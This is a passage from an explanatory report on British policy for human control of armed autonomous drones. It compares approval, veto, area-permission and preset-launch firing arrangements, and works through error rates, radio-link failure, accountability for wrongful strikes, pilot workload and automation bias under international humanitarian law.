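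The statement closest to policy is a written answer of 23 April 2026 by Luke Pollard, then a defence minister. An MP had asked whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to operate "fully autonomous lethal operations". Pollard replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), that the ministry "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement, but he did not promise that a person would approve each shot.

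In 2023 the Conservative MP Theresa Villiers asked James Cartlidge, then the procurement minister, to agree that weapons should always be under "direct human control". Cartlidge avoided that promise and instead used the government's standard wording, context-appropriate human involvement, according to Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems*.

Other statements are vaguer. In an answer published in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), the ministry told MPs on 17 July 2026 that its AI programmes would "accelerate decision-making" and improve targeting, but did not say who would make the decisions. In November the head of the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, said that technology "must enhance human judgement, not replace accountability", according to Forces News' *Airpower*. He also predicted that the combat aircraft after Tempest would probably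 have no pilots. BAE Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft* promises "meaningful human command and control retained throughout".

All of this would fit a drone that waits for a pilot's approval. It would also fit one that finds and attacks targets by itself within limits set by a commander, because the commander would still be accountable and could reasonably claim to be in command. The clearest hint either way is still the May 2026 remark by Al Carns, then armed forces minister, about taking the human out of the loop when required.

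### Four ways to give permission

The MOD has not published a list of possible firing arrangements. The four below are examples, and real drones might switch between them during a flight.

- **Approval:** the drone proposes a target and fires only if a person approves that shot.
- **Veto:** the drone warns that it is about to fire and goes ahead unless a person stops it in time.
- **Area permission:** a person permits attacks on a class of target within an area and a period. The drone chooses among whatever it finds there. The person can withdraw the permission but does not see each target beforehand.
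- **Preset launch:** a person launches the drone with its target or limits already set, and nobody can change them afterwards.

The consequences in the table follow from how each arrangement works, since no published rule covers them.

| Arrangement | Who tells targets from civilians | Who judges proportionality | If the radio link fails | Who answers first for a wrongful strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
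| Approval | Software proposes and a person confirms | The person who approves the shot | The drone can't get permission for new attacks | The person who approved the shot |
| Veto | Software, unless a person spots a mistake | A commander beforehand, and the supervisor if there is time | The drone holds fire, or the veto disappears | The supervisor and the commander who chose this arrangement |
| Area permission | Software, within a class that the commander chose | The commander, for the whole area and period | The drone continues until its time runs out, unless its programming stops it | The commander who gave the permission |
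| Preset launch | People if they set a specific target, otherwise software | The commander, before launch | Nothing changes | The commander who ordered the launch |

International humanitarian law (IHL) makes people responsible for these judgements. They can use facts supplied by software, but they cannot transfer the duty to it. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must judge whether the attack is proportionate.

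When an operator must approve each strike, they can weigh the value of hitting a particular radar against the risk to the people living nearby. A veto system looks similar on a screen, but the drone fires unless the operator stops it. A moment's distraction could therefore let a strike go ahead, whereas under an approval system it would only mean a missed opportunity to fire.

With area permission, the commander has to judge proportionality before the details of each attack are known. The commander can do this if even the worst attack that the limits allow would be lawful. On an uninhabited island, a commander might be confident that destroying any radar would harm no civilians. In a port, the worst case might be an attack on a radar lorry parked beside a full ferry. The commander could forbid attacks within 300 metres of a building or a ship, but the software would then measure distance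 rather than judge proportionality, and the rule would protect only the people the commander had thought of.

A target's military value can also change. Destroying a radar at two o'clock might open a path for a group of Typhoons. By three o'clock the Typhoons may have returned to base, and civilian harm that was acceptable an hour earlier could be excessive. A time limit therefore protects civilians even if the software never makes a mistake.

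As with Storm Fire, software chooses the target in a preset launch only if people tell the drone to search for one instead of giving it coordinates.

According to Cole and Wilkinson, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. But people must have built, programmed and sent the drone, so human involvement at some stage cannot be enough to make an attack acceptable.

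### Would British policy permit all four?

British policy excludes none of the four arrangements by name. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts both real-time supervision, which includes approval and a veto, and limits set in advance, which area permission and a preset launch rely on. The ministry judges each use by its context, so an arrangement that complies with the policy over the open sea could breach it over a town.

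Several of the ministry's published duties would still make area permission or a preset launch unacceptable in particular cases:

- The software cannot reliably tell the permitted targets from the civilian objects in that place.
- The area is so large, or the period so long, that the commander cannot predict what the drone will meet.
- The weather, terrain or targets differ from those in which the team tested the software.
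- The people setting the limits do not understand the system well enough to set sensible ones.
- Nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for the attack.

A preset launch needs tighter limits than area permission because the commander cannot stop the drone if circumstances change. A commander who has given area permission can withdraw it by radio if, for example, refugees start using a road.

Attacks on people would be much harder to justify under either arrangement than attacks on radars. International humanitarian law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and either can happen in seconds. Limits on where and when a drone may fire cannot account for such a sudden change. The drone would have to recognise it by itself, or a person would have to watch for it. Britain has not promised to avoid attacks on people, but it would struggle to show that a commander who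 set limits an hour earlier had controlled the outcome.

A pilot's approval would not guarantee compliance with the policy either. Someone who sees a red square for three seconds, with no picture of the target or its surroundings, can hardly exercise the human judgement that the ministry calls essential.

### Illustration: a hundred seconds in the air

Suppose that a drone and an enemy fighter are 60 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres a second. They will meet in 100 seconds:

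60,000 metres ÷ 600 metres per second = 100 seconds

The drone has to fire well before then. If it must launch its missile while the enemy is at least 24 kilometres away, the time to decide falls to 60 seconds. If five drones each face a different aircraft at the same moment and one person must approve every shot, that person has 12 seconds for each.

Twelve seconds might be enough to confirm one clear identification, but the fifth drone has to wait 48 seconds for its turn, while its opponent comes almost 29 kilometres closer. If the person reviews only two of the five targets in time, an approval system leaves three enemy aircraft free to attack, whereas a veto system fires at those three without any human having looked at them.

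Adding people would help more than moving them closer to the drones, because distance adds little delay. A radio signal covers 500 miles in about three thousandths of a second, and a relay through a distant satellite adds well under a second. According to TWZ, a mission commander on the ground can also control Brontanax, so the RAF could share the five decisions with people there. Whether a pilot could supervise several drones while flying a fighter is a separate problem.

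The drone may also be able to gain time by turning away and matching the enemy's speed, which would stop the gap from closing. The RAF would not want its drones to retreat from every fight, especially if they were protecting a Typhoon. But danger to an uncrewed drone is a weaker reason to let software fire than danger to a ship's crew.

A minute may be too short even for trained people with one target. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the jet as a missile and that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The operators chose to fire on the basis of that mistaken classification.

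### Illustration: two hundred vehicles on the ground

Air-defence radars are a likely target for the RAF's drones. Drone Wars UK's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* points out that the RAF's 2024 strategy puts much of its emphasis on overwhelming enemy air defences.

Suppose that a recogniser wrongly marks 0.5% of the civilian vehicles it sees as radars. A commander gives a drone area permission for one hour, and during that hour it examines 200 civilian vehicles. The expected number of mistakes is one:

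200 × 0.005 = 1

This is an average, and if the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one. If the area also contains two real radars and the software finds both, about one in three of its targets will be a civilian vehicle, even though the software is 99.5% accurate on civilian vehicles.

Now suppose that an air-to-air recogniser has the same error rate and that the airspace has been cleared, so that the drone meets only four aircraft that it should not attack. The expected number of mistakes is 0.02, or one in every 50 such patrols:

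4 × 0.005 = 0.02

The error rate is the same, but the expected number of mistakes is 50 times lower. This is the best argument for letting human involvement depend on context. Banning area permission everywhere would prohibit the patrol in cleared airspace because of a danger that exists mainly on the road.

The same arithmetic shows why area and duration matter. Suppose 50 of the 200 civilian vehicles are in the area when the patrol begins, the other 150 arrive over the hour, and the drone examines each vehicle once.

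| Patrol | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75 | 0.4 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 1 |
| 1 hour, half the area | about 100 | 0.5 |
| 3 hours | 500 | 2.5 |

Without limits on area and time, nobody could fill in this table, because the commander would not know how many vehicles the drone might examine and could not estimate the risk to civilians. The calculation supports the ministry's argument that one level of control cannot suit every mission, but it also supports the campaigners who want some limit on area and duration to be compulsory for all missions.

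### What the sums leave out

These sums count mistakes, but some mistakes kill more people than others. If each of the 200 civilian vehicles carries two people, the patrol over the road will wrongly attack two people on average. If one of the four aircraft is an airliner with 200 people on board, the expected number of deaths from that aircraft alone is one (200 × 0.005). Most of the air patrol's apparent safety therefore depends on the airspace being clear, which somebody has to keep checking.

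The sums also depend on each mistake being independent of the others. Real mistakes tend to cluster, like the radar finder's mistakes about crane lorries. A recogniser with an overall error rate of 0.5% might mark half the lorries of one model as radars and make no other mistakes. It would then be expected to make five mistakes about an aid convoy of ten such lorries, and none on a road where nobody drives that model. Sending more drones to check would not help if they all ran the same software, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

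An enemy will also try to make the software misidentify targets. It could build cheap decoys to attract missiles, or disguise a real radar as a bread van. If the RAF then retrained the software to be suspicious of bread vans, it would put every real bread van at greater risk. The RAF could learn little about these effects from tests against an opponent who does not react.

Even a perfect recogniser would not make every attack lawful. A missile can hit a genuine radar and kill the family in the house next door, and that strike would still count as a success in the calculations. They also leave out the harm done by targets that the drone misses, such as a radar that survives and guides a missile at a Typhoon. A commander has to weigh that danger too, and it is the main reason a very cautious setting is not always the safest for the British side.

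### When the radio link fails

A jammed or broken link causes the fewest problems before a pilot has approved an attack, because a drone that needs approval will not fire without it. Losing the link is more difficult to handle after the pilot has approved the attack but before the drone has released its weapon. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so an approval that was sound when the pilot gave it could soon be out of date. The RAF could make each approval expire after a few seconds, or cancel it if the drone's own sensors detect something new near the target.

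After the drone fires a missile, the link matters only if the missile can receive an order to turn away. Article 57 requires people to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They cannot do this if the drone cannot show them what is happening or receive their order. A weapon is not unlawful merely because it lacks a link, and armed forces have long used missiles that nobody can recall. But the people planning an attack have to allow for the loss of control when they choose the weapon.

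A veto is the most fragile arrangement, because silence could mean either that the supervisor has agreed or that the enemy has jammed the radio. For a veto to work safely, the drone would have to receive a regular signal confirming that the link was working, and hold fire when the signal stopped. Otherwise, jamming would turn the veto into an area permission, or even a preset launch, without any British officer deciding on the change.

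But an enemy could then protect its radars with a strong enough transmitter, and the RAF would be under pressure to loosen the setting. The commander could set a compromise before the flight. For example, a drone that lost contact might be allowed to finish attacking a radar that a person had already approved as a target, but then have to fly home without choosing new ones. It might also have broader permission to shoot at aircraft attacking it in cleared airspace than at vehicles on a road.

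Such a rule is needed even when a person is at the controls. When an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, an Iranian general said the operator could not reach his superiors for approval and had ten seconds to decide. Holding fire without approval would have been a safer default.

Published British policy contains no rule for what an armed drone should do if it loses contact during an attack. Choosing that default is part of the human involvement, since it determines how the weapon will act when people can no longer reach it. A commander who left the choice to the manufacturer would give up one of the more important decisions in the attack.

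### Missiles that already find their own targets

British aircraft have carried weapons with some of this autonomy for years. Brimstone, an anti-tank missile, entered RAF service in 2005. After launch, the original version could search for vehicles with its own radar and compare the echoes with stored patterns, so the crew did not have to pick out an individual tank. They could set it to ignore everything before a certain point on its path and to destroy itself if it found no suitable target.

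The RAF later changed the human role for the war in Afghanistan, where it wanted crews to identify and follow individual targets. The manufacturer therefore gave the missile an additional seeker that homes on a laser spot. In September 2011, two Tornados fired 24 of the older radar-guided missiles at a column of armoured vehicles in the Libyan desert. The crews had chosen the column but left the missiles to select which vehicles to hit. British forces were adapting human control to the context well before the ministry adopted the phrase.

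Air-to-air missiles such as Meteor offer a weaker precedent, because the pilot has normally chosen a particular aircraft before firing. The missile flies towards it with the help of radio updates, then switches on its own radar for the final approach. At that stage it has some autonomy and could in principle find the wrong aircraft.

These weapons weaken the claim that software must never choose among targets in a British attack, since anyone who holds that view would also have to object to the original Brimstone. But they do not justify sending a drone to hunt for hours, because a commander's control over a Brimstone comes mostly from keeping its search short and close to the launching aircraft.

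A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can move one kilometre during a missile's one-minute flight, so the crew's knowledge of the area is still nearly correct when the missile arrives. During a two-hour drone patrol, the lorry could move 120 kilometres. By the end of the patrol, every vehicle the commander knew about could have left, and others could have taken their place.

A drone may also attack several times, and each attack changes the situation for the next. For example, people might run towards the first burning vehicle to help. The drone's missile may also have a seeker, which selects a target after the drone has selected one. The drone might correctly select a radar while the missile homes in on a tanker lorry beside it. Testing the drone and missile separately would not show how often this happened.

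In one respect, a reusable drone could be safer than a missile. A Brimstone missile that finds only a doubtful target must attack it or destroy itself, whereas a drone can circle, look from another angle, ask a person or bring its weapons home. The RAF would therefore have less excuse for a drone that fired on a doubtful target. A drone that survives also returns with recordings that may reveal a fault before the next flight.

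### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

Critics of autonomous weapons warn of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does something terrible and nobody can fairly be blamed. In a well-known version of the argument from 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that programmers cannot foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do, commanders do not choose its individual targets, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that if somebody must be responsible for every killing in war, using such weapons would be wrong.

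The UK Ministry of Defence listed the responsibility gap among the main challenges of military AI in 2022, but maintained that human responsibility "cannot be removed". In 2024, it explained that it assigns accountability through duty holders for safety, a framework of rules for conducting operations, and the chain of command, which applies the rules of engagement. In its view, new technology becomes part of this existing system.

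Accountability for a wrongful strike falls mostly on the chain of command, because the duty holders for military aircraft are responsible for safe flying rather than for the choice of target. The chain of command ensures that somebody has to answer for the strike. An officer who orders a patrol cannot escape an inquiry by saying that the software chose the lorry, but this does not settle whether the officer deserves blame.

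Suppose a drone with area permission destroys a lorry carrying fish and kills the driver. If the commander knew that about 200 civilian vehicles would pass and that the error rate was 0.5%, one wrongful attack was the expected result, and the commander could hardly call it bad luck. If the commander had reliable information that only four vehicles would pass, the expected number of wrongful attacks was 0.02, and the decision might have been reasonable. If the error rate was actually 5% because the testers had used only summer photographs, more of the blame belongs to them and to whoever accepted their work.

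This partly answers Sparrow. Nobody can foresee each mistake, but people can measure how often mistakes happen and decide whether to accept that risk, and they can fairly be held responsible for that decision. His objection is stronger when nobody knows the error rate, or when the weapon meets conditions in which its makers never tested it.

Civilians will sometimes die even though everybody acted sensibly, as can happen when an ordinary bomb's guidance fails. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake would seldom lead to a conviction. British service law has a lower threshold, under which it is an offence to perform a duty negligently. Britain as a state also remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. The chain of command therefore settles who is accountable more fully than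 it settles who is personally to blame.

Requiring a pilot's approval could also leave the pilot with all the blame for a mistake. If engineers design a display that hides doubtful cases, and planners give one person five drones to watch, it would be unfair to treat that person as the sole cause. The UK Ministry of Defence recognises that software which sorts and filters information can complicate responsibility, and that some responsibility may extend to suppliers. An inquiry would need to know what the pilot saw, for how long, and what the system left out.

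Human approval also does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the American strike on the school in Minab was a potential war crime, according to Cole and Wilkinson, but months later the Pentagon had still not published its own investigation.

An inquiry can begin only if somebody learns that an attack went wrong. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the MOD for failing to record civilian harm, a particular concern for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence. This failure matters more as people see less of each attack. A pilot who approves an attack has at least looked at the target and may remember a detail that later seems wrong. After a preset launch with no radio link, the only evidence may be the drone's own recording, which is lost if the drone is a one-way model.

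## What may a drone do by itself short of firing, and can a pilot supervise it?

British policy allows a drone to do most things by itself short of firing, provided that people set suitable limits and answer for the result. The 2022 standard covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so a drone that only navigates, watches or passes on information falls outside it. Experiments suggest that one person can supervise several drones if each needs little attention. There is much less public evidence on whether a pilot can supervise drones while flying a fighter in combat.

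### Which rules apply to which behaviour?

People must still be involved when a drone is unarmed. In its 2024 reply to the Lords committee, the UK Government committed to context-appropriate human involvement throughout the life of "AI-enabled military systems", of which weapons are only one kind. In a footnote to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the same for autonomous systems in general. But Britain's promise not to develop "fully autonomous" systems covers only weapons. A badly supervised surveillance drone might therefore breach JSP 936 without breaking that promise.

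JSP 936 applies only to AI. A drone that loses contact and flies home along a stored route may not need AI, in which case the air safety rules matter more. But JSP 936 does cover most of the more advanced behaviour that the RAF wants. The ministry names object recognition, the division of tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces, and "mission tactics engines", which presumably suggest or choose how to carry out a mission.

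No official document goes through a drone's behaviours one by one. The table applies the published rules to eight of them.

| Behaviour | Does the weapons standard apply? | Main risk for people to control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Not by itself | The drone flies over a town or a neutral country |
| Flying in formation | No | It hits a crewed aircraft |
| Evading a missile | No | It leaves the area that its commander set |
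| Sharing sensor data | Not by itself | One drone's mistake reaches every aircraft on the network |
| Recognising targets | Only as part of a weapon that also selects and attacks | A pilot or another machine acts on a false match |
| Dividing tasks among drones | Yes, if software assigns armed drones to targets they will attack | A drone attacks with an unsuitable weapon |
| Jamming | Probably not | The enemy misreads the situation, or fighting spreads |
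| Returning after a lost link | Only if the drone can still attack on the way | It attacks on out-of-date permission |

The words "not by itself" matter because an armed drone combines these behaviours. Suppose a drone is hunting for radars and its software chooses the northern of two roads to save fuel. The choice affects which radar the drone finds, but it would be odd to call fuel planning a decision to attack. If the software chose the northern road because it predicted an easier target there, route planning would have become part of target selection.

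Software that divides tasks among drones can change an attack after a pilot has approved it. For example, a pilot might approve an attack on a radar by a drone with a small missile, but the enemy shoots that drone down. The software then gives the target to a second drone, which carries a larger missile and approaches over houses. The pilot judged the danger to civilians for a different weapon and direction. The RAF could let the software reassign a target only if the new attack would be no more dangerous to civilians, and otherwise require the pilot to approve the new attack.

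### Is jamming an attack?

Jamming is a hostile act that releases no munition. StormShroud protects crewed jets by "blinding enemy radars", according to the RAF's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power*. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, describes the effect as "disruption and deception".

The British weapons standard does not define "attack". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and lawyers generally do not count ordinary radar jamming as violence, because the radar works again when the jamming stops. If the ministry uses the word in this sense, the standard would not apply to a drone that finds, chooses and jams a radar without human approval.

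American policy is more explicit about force without explosives. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" by autonomous weapon systems. But it exempts unarmed platforms, so whether it applies to a drone like StormShroud would depend on whether a jammer counts as a weapon.

Jamming is not one of the "kinetic effects" for which JSP 936 requires special attention, though a new form of it might qualify as a novel or contentious use. The general duties would apply to any AI in the jammer, but the RAF did not mention AI when it announced StormShroud.

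There is a good case for letting a jammer react by itself, because some radars change frequency many times a second, too fast for an operator to choose each response. People can decide which types of radar to jam, where and for how long, and leave the details of the signal to the machine. A jamming mistake is also usually easier to reverse than a missile strike.

Jamming can still get people killed. A military radar may help to keep civil aircraft apart, and an air-defence crew with a false radar picture may fire at the wrong aircraft. Near a tense border, the other side might take jamming as the start of an attack. These dangers depend mostly on when and where the jamming begins, so a commander should decide both, even if the weapons standard does not require it.

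The RAF bought StormShroud as an Urgent Capability Requirement, and delivery took a year from approval. The RAF calls the drone one of its first "high-risk capabilities", which enter service with a "balanced and risk-aware approach to assurance". More jammers may follow. Defense-Aerospace's *RAF Expands Loyal Wingman Program with New UK ACP Tranche 2 Requirements* (2025) describes a £20 million notice seeking electromagnetic warfare equipment and software that reduces hands-on control "under human supervision". Contracts would run from April 2027.

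### When software ranks the targets

A drone that only ranks targets for a pilot may still determine which one the pilot attacks. Suppose it finds 12 vehicles and ranks them, and the pilot has time to look closely at two. The pilot is free to attack any of the 12, but will probably choose one of the top two.

As with the Digital Targeting Web, whether the weapons standard covers this list depends on whether the software is part of the weapon. The standard should apply if the drone itself attacks the vehicle the pilot picks, but probably not if the pilot fires the Typhoon's own missile. The list is then only advice to the pilot, and JSP 936 applies instead.

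For AI that advises an operator, JSP 936 recommends that projects identify the operator's other sources of information, and where these come from, to show how much the AI may influence a decision. It also recommends including that influence in their risk analysis.

A project could measure how much a ranked target list influences pilots. In a hypothetical simulator trial, pilots choose between five targets and pick the top-ranked one 90% of the time. This might only mean that the ranking is good. The researchers then shuffle the list at random without telling the pilots. If the pilots judge for themselves, they should now pick the top target about 20% of the time. If they still pick it 70% of the time, its position on the list is strongly influencing their choices.

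Two Dstl scientists, Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (2024), offer a more detailed way to judge whether a person is in control. Drawing on NATO research, they list six things that vary by degree:

- freedom to choose between the available actions;
- the ability to change what the system does, at the time or beforehand;
- enough time to decide and step in;
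- an accurate understanding of the situation;
- an understanding of the system and the quality of its information;
- the ability to predict how the system will behave.

The pilot with the ranked list has plenty of the first and perhaps very little of the third and fourth. Boardman and McNeish discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy, has little power over the outcome, and may end up taking the blame for it.

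The paper also reproduces draft requirements that a project could test, such as giving a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. Each project must supply the bracketed value. If the ministry published such values, even as ranges, outsiders would have the minimum that British policy now lacks. The paper is research and does not represent ministry policy.

### How many drones can one person supervise?

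The answer depends on how often each drone needs help and for how long. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate in 2003, which they called fan-out. If a drone can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can look after four:

(60 + 20) ÷ 20 = 4

A person who must spend half their time flying another aircraft could supervise only two drones. If better software lets each drone operate alone for ten minutes, the limit for a full-time supervisor rises to 31. The formula assumes that drones need help one at a time, but in a fight, four may need it within the same ten seconds.

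This helps explain why published experiments seem to disagree. Researchers at Oregon State University tested pilots from Wing, a company that delivers parcels with highly autonomous drones. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) reports no significant change in overall workload as the pilots took on more drones, in tests that included bad weather and encounters with crewed aircraft, which challenges the common view that performance must fall as numbers rise. The university's *Drones for disaster response* also reports that pilots could supervise four aircraft even in complex situations. Neither study involved an enemy trying to deceive the drones or shoot them down.

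People can manage fewer drones when they have to direct each mission as well as check that the aircraft is working. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), experienced military operators could monitor up to 15 drones but control the missions and sensors of only about three. One person controlling three drones missed 3% of the vehicle exits they were watching for, while a team of three doing the same work missed 1%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eight operators, but a missed vehicle could matter a great deal if it was a bus driving towards a target.

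*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (2020) found a similar pattern among ground operators who analysed sensor data and sent drones to different areas. They managed three drones fairly comfortably and had more trouble with more than six. One reason is that any two drones might get in each other's way, and the number of pairs rises from three with three drones to 15 with six. Software that grouped the drones into teams helped, because the operators could direct a team instead of each aircraft.

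### Supervising from a fighter

A fighter pilot has to fly, watch for threats, talk on the radio and use the aircraft's own weapons, so the most relevant experiments have put real fighter pilots in simulators. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator* (2019) describes four weeks of trials with eight German Air Force pilots, two each week. Each pilot trained for about two days and flew six missions from take-off to landing.

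The Munich researchers had already tested the control of three combat drones from a single-seat fighter. The pilots completed every mission, but the high degree of automation sometimes left them with too little to do, which can make a person slow to notice problems. The later system let pilots vary how much they delegated, from a task for one drone to a task for a whole team. We cannot tell from eight pilots in a simulator how crews would cope after weeks of war, but these trials are more relevant to the RAF's problem than tests with delivery drones.

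BAE Systems has reached a similar view of the workload. Its test pilot Andrew Mallery-Blythe demonstrated control of drones from a Typhoon simulator on 18 June 2026 (Jennings, 2026, *BAE Systems concepting Eurofighter control of CCAs for LTE*). A month later he told journalists that closely controlling each drone would be "far too much workload" (Newdick, 2026, *Typhoons Paired With CCA Fighter Drones Armed With Meteor Missiles*). To reduce the workload, the company proposes a single large display and simple commands given with the buttons already on the throttle and stick. The demonstrations show how the system might work, but BAE has not published error rates or workload measurements that would show how well pilots perform.

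One of those commands lets the drones attack. In a company's scenario with two Typhoons and four drones, the pilot draws a "kill box" on the display before enemy aircraft arrive, then presses a button to authorise the drones to "engage anything that enters that kill box". This form of area permission reduces the pilot's workload by removing the decision about each target, which is the decision many critics most want a person to make. The scenario is a concept and does not commit the RAF.

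The pilot would still need to watch the box. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second would cross a box 30 kilometres wide in two minutes:

30,000 metres ÷ 250 metres per second = 120 seconds

Drawing the box takes a few seconds, but making sure it stays free of civilian aircraft is continuous work. A pilot busy with another threat for three minutes could miss an airliner's whole crossing. The drones would then have to recognise the airliner by themselves, or somebody else would have to be watching.

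Researchers have so far used flight tests to answer other questions. In April 2024, QinetiQ (2024) announced the first British demonstration of a crewed aircraft working with an autonomous jet drone. It ran the demonstration with Dstl, the Royal Navy and the Air and Space Warfare Centre. A crewed jet flew from Boscombe Down in southern England towards the Hebrides, took control of a Banshee drone and gave it orders, which the drone carried out automatically at 350 knots. The mission also included several simulated Banshees, according to Defense Advancement's *Jet Aircraft Pairs with UAV in UK’s First Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Demonstration*.

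D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that in early October 2026 the pilot of an American single-seat F-22 fighter took control of a YFQ-44A combat drone in flight for the first time. The US Air Force intends the F-22 to be the first fighter to direct such drones, according to Trevithick (2026) in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*. The test shows that a crewed jet can direct a drone in the air, but supervising five of them while under attack, as British ministers envisage, is much harder.

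### Too much trust, or too little

A pilot with enough time may still follow the machine when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and her colleagues, students watched gauges during a simplified flight task. Students without a computerised aid responded correctly to 97% of certain important events. Those whose aid failed to mention the same events responded correctly to only 59%, although the gauges showed them. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

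Training may help people judge how far to trust AI, but a little may be worse than none. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a computer or a human analyst. The participants were not fighter pilots, and nobody's life was at stake. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it somewhat. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

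This supports JSP 936's emphasis on training. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it essential to train users in a wide variety of situations, including unusual ones where the team must return to older ways of working, so that they learn when to trust a system. The ministry has also promised to explore licences for military AI operators, with regular re-certification where appropriate. A licence would be more useful if the test included cases in which the software gave wrong answers with high confidence.

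Automation can also improve a pilot's judgement. Suppose four drones each need 15 seconds of routine attention every minute, for tasks such as checking fuel and adjusting routes, leaving the pilot no time for anything else. If software does two-thirds of that work, the pilot gains 40 seconds a minute, which might be enough to examine a picture of a target and notice a school bus beside it. The Munich researchers have also built software that warns a pilot of problems with an order and suggests alternatives.

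In its 2022 policy statement, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts this kind of argument, saying there may be a "strong ethical case" for AI that leads to a more ethical outcome. But the benefit depends on how the RAF uses the time the AI saves. If the RAF gives the pilot 12 drones instead of four, routine work fills the minute again, and the pilot is responsible for three times as many aircraft.

### Moving the supervisor

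One way to reduce the fighter pilot's load is to have someone else supervise the drones. Some air forces plan to put a drone controller in the back seat of a two-seat fighter. This would be difficult for Britain, because the F-35B has one seat and the RAF has scrapped its oldest two-seat Typhoons.

The supervisor could fly in a different aircraft. In tests with Lockheed Martin, the Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) at the University of Iowa had a "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet use a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled jets, which then worked together against two mock enemy aircraft, using simulated weapons. The software handled much of the fight, so the battle manager could select targets without steering the jets. However, a battle manager who relies on the drones' own sensors can still choose a misidentified target.

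Supervisors on the ground have more space and more colleagues than a pilot, and they don't have to work in a cockpit under fire. The RAF already works partly this way with StormShroud, which small teams from 216 Squadron operate in contact with the Typhoon and F-35B squadrons. The team of three in the 2016 experiment also did better than one person with the same number of drones. But a ground team depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam, and it may know less than the pilot about what is happening near the aircraft.

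Like the ministry, Boardman and McNeish see limits set beforehand as the fallback when nobody can supervise in real time, for instance because there are too many systems to watch. They also warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control of the whole when several interact. For example, two supervisors might each sensibly send drones to attack the same radar, but from opposite sides, so that civilians fleeing one attack move into the path of the other.

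Sharing the work between the pilot and a ground team would ease some of these problems, but it needs a clear rule about who is in charge of each drone at any moment. Otherwise each may assume that the other is watching the kill box.

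## What happens when partners or suppliers follow other rules?

Britain applies its own law and policy to any AI that its forces use, whoever made it. Its requirements are less strict for AI that it shares with other countries or sells to them, and it cannot set those countries' rules. The RAF may have to deal with both cases, because Storm Fighter could contain foreign software and Tempest pilots may one day direct Italian or Japanese drones.

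### Foreign and shared AI under JSP 936

Before Britain uses AI from abroad, the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) must be satisfied that the software and its data meet the 2022 policy. The UK Ministry of Defence lets RAISOs act through local delegates and requires a statement of ethical assurance. The duty still applies if British engineers train the software further.

When Britain shares or exports its own AI, the RAISO only "should" be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the recipient will use it in line with British policy. The ministry accepts that partners may develop or use AI in ways incompatible with that policy.

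Some difference is reasonable, since Britain controls whether its own forces fly a drone but not what a foreign air force does. Britain does have influence before a sale, but JSP 936 does not require it to use that influence, for example by writing conditions into the contract. Separately, export licensing rules require ministers to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will seriously violate international humanitarian law (IHL). A buyer could pass that test and still allow its drones more freedom than Britain would.

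The ministry promises to "always apply the relevant UK legal and ethical framework" to AI that it uses abroad. The AI should also be compatible with the law and ethics of the country where Britain uses it, where reasonably practicable. If the RAF flew Storm Fighter from an Italian base, British rules would apply in full, and officers should also consider Italian ones.

Common standards would make these checks easier. Britain supports a NATO board that is developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which might save allies from repeating each other's tests. Japan is not in NATO, so the standard would not automatically cover all three Tempest partners.

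### Italy and Japan

Like Britain, both partners say that people must keep control of weapons. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Italy supported a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and the second would regulate others that make their own decisions in critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets. Italy wanted states to develop these rules within the CCW talks in Geneva. Its list of prohibited weapons is closer to Britain's than to the Red Cross's, but Italy presents the two tiers as a plan for new rules, while Britain considers existing law sufficient.

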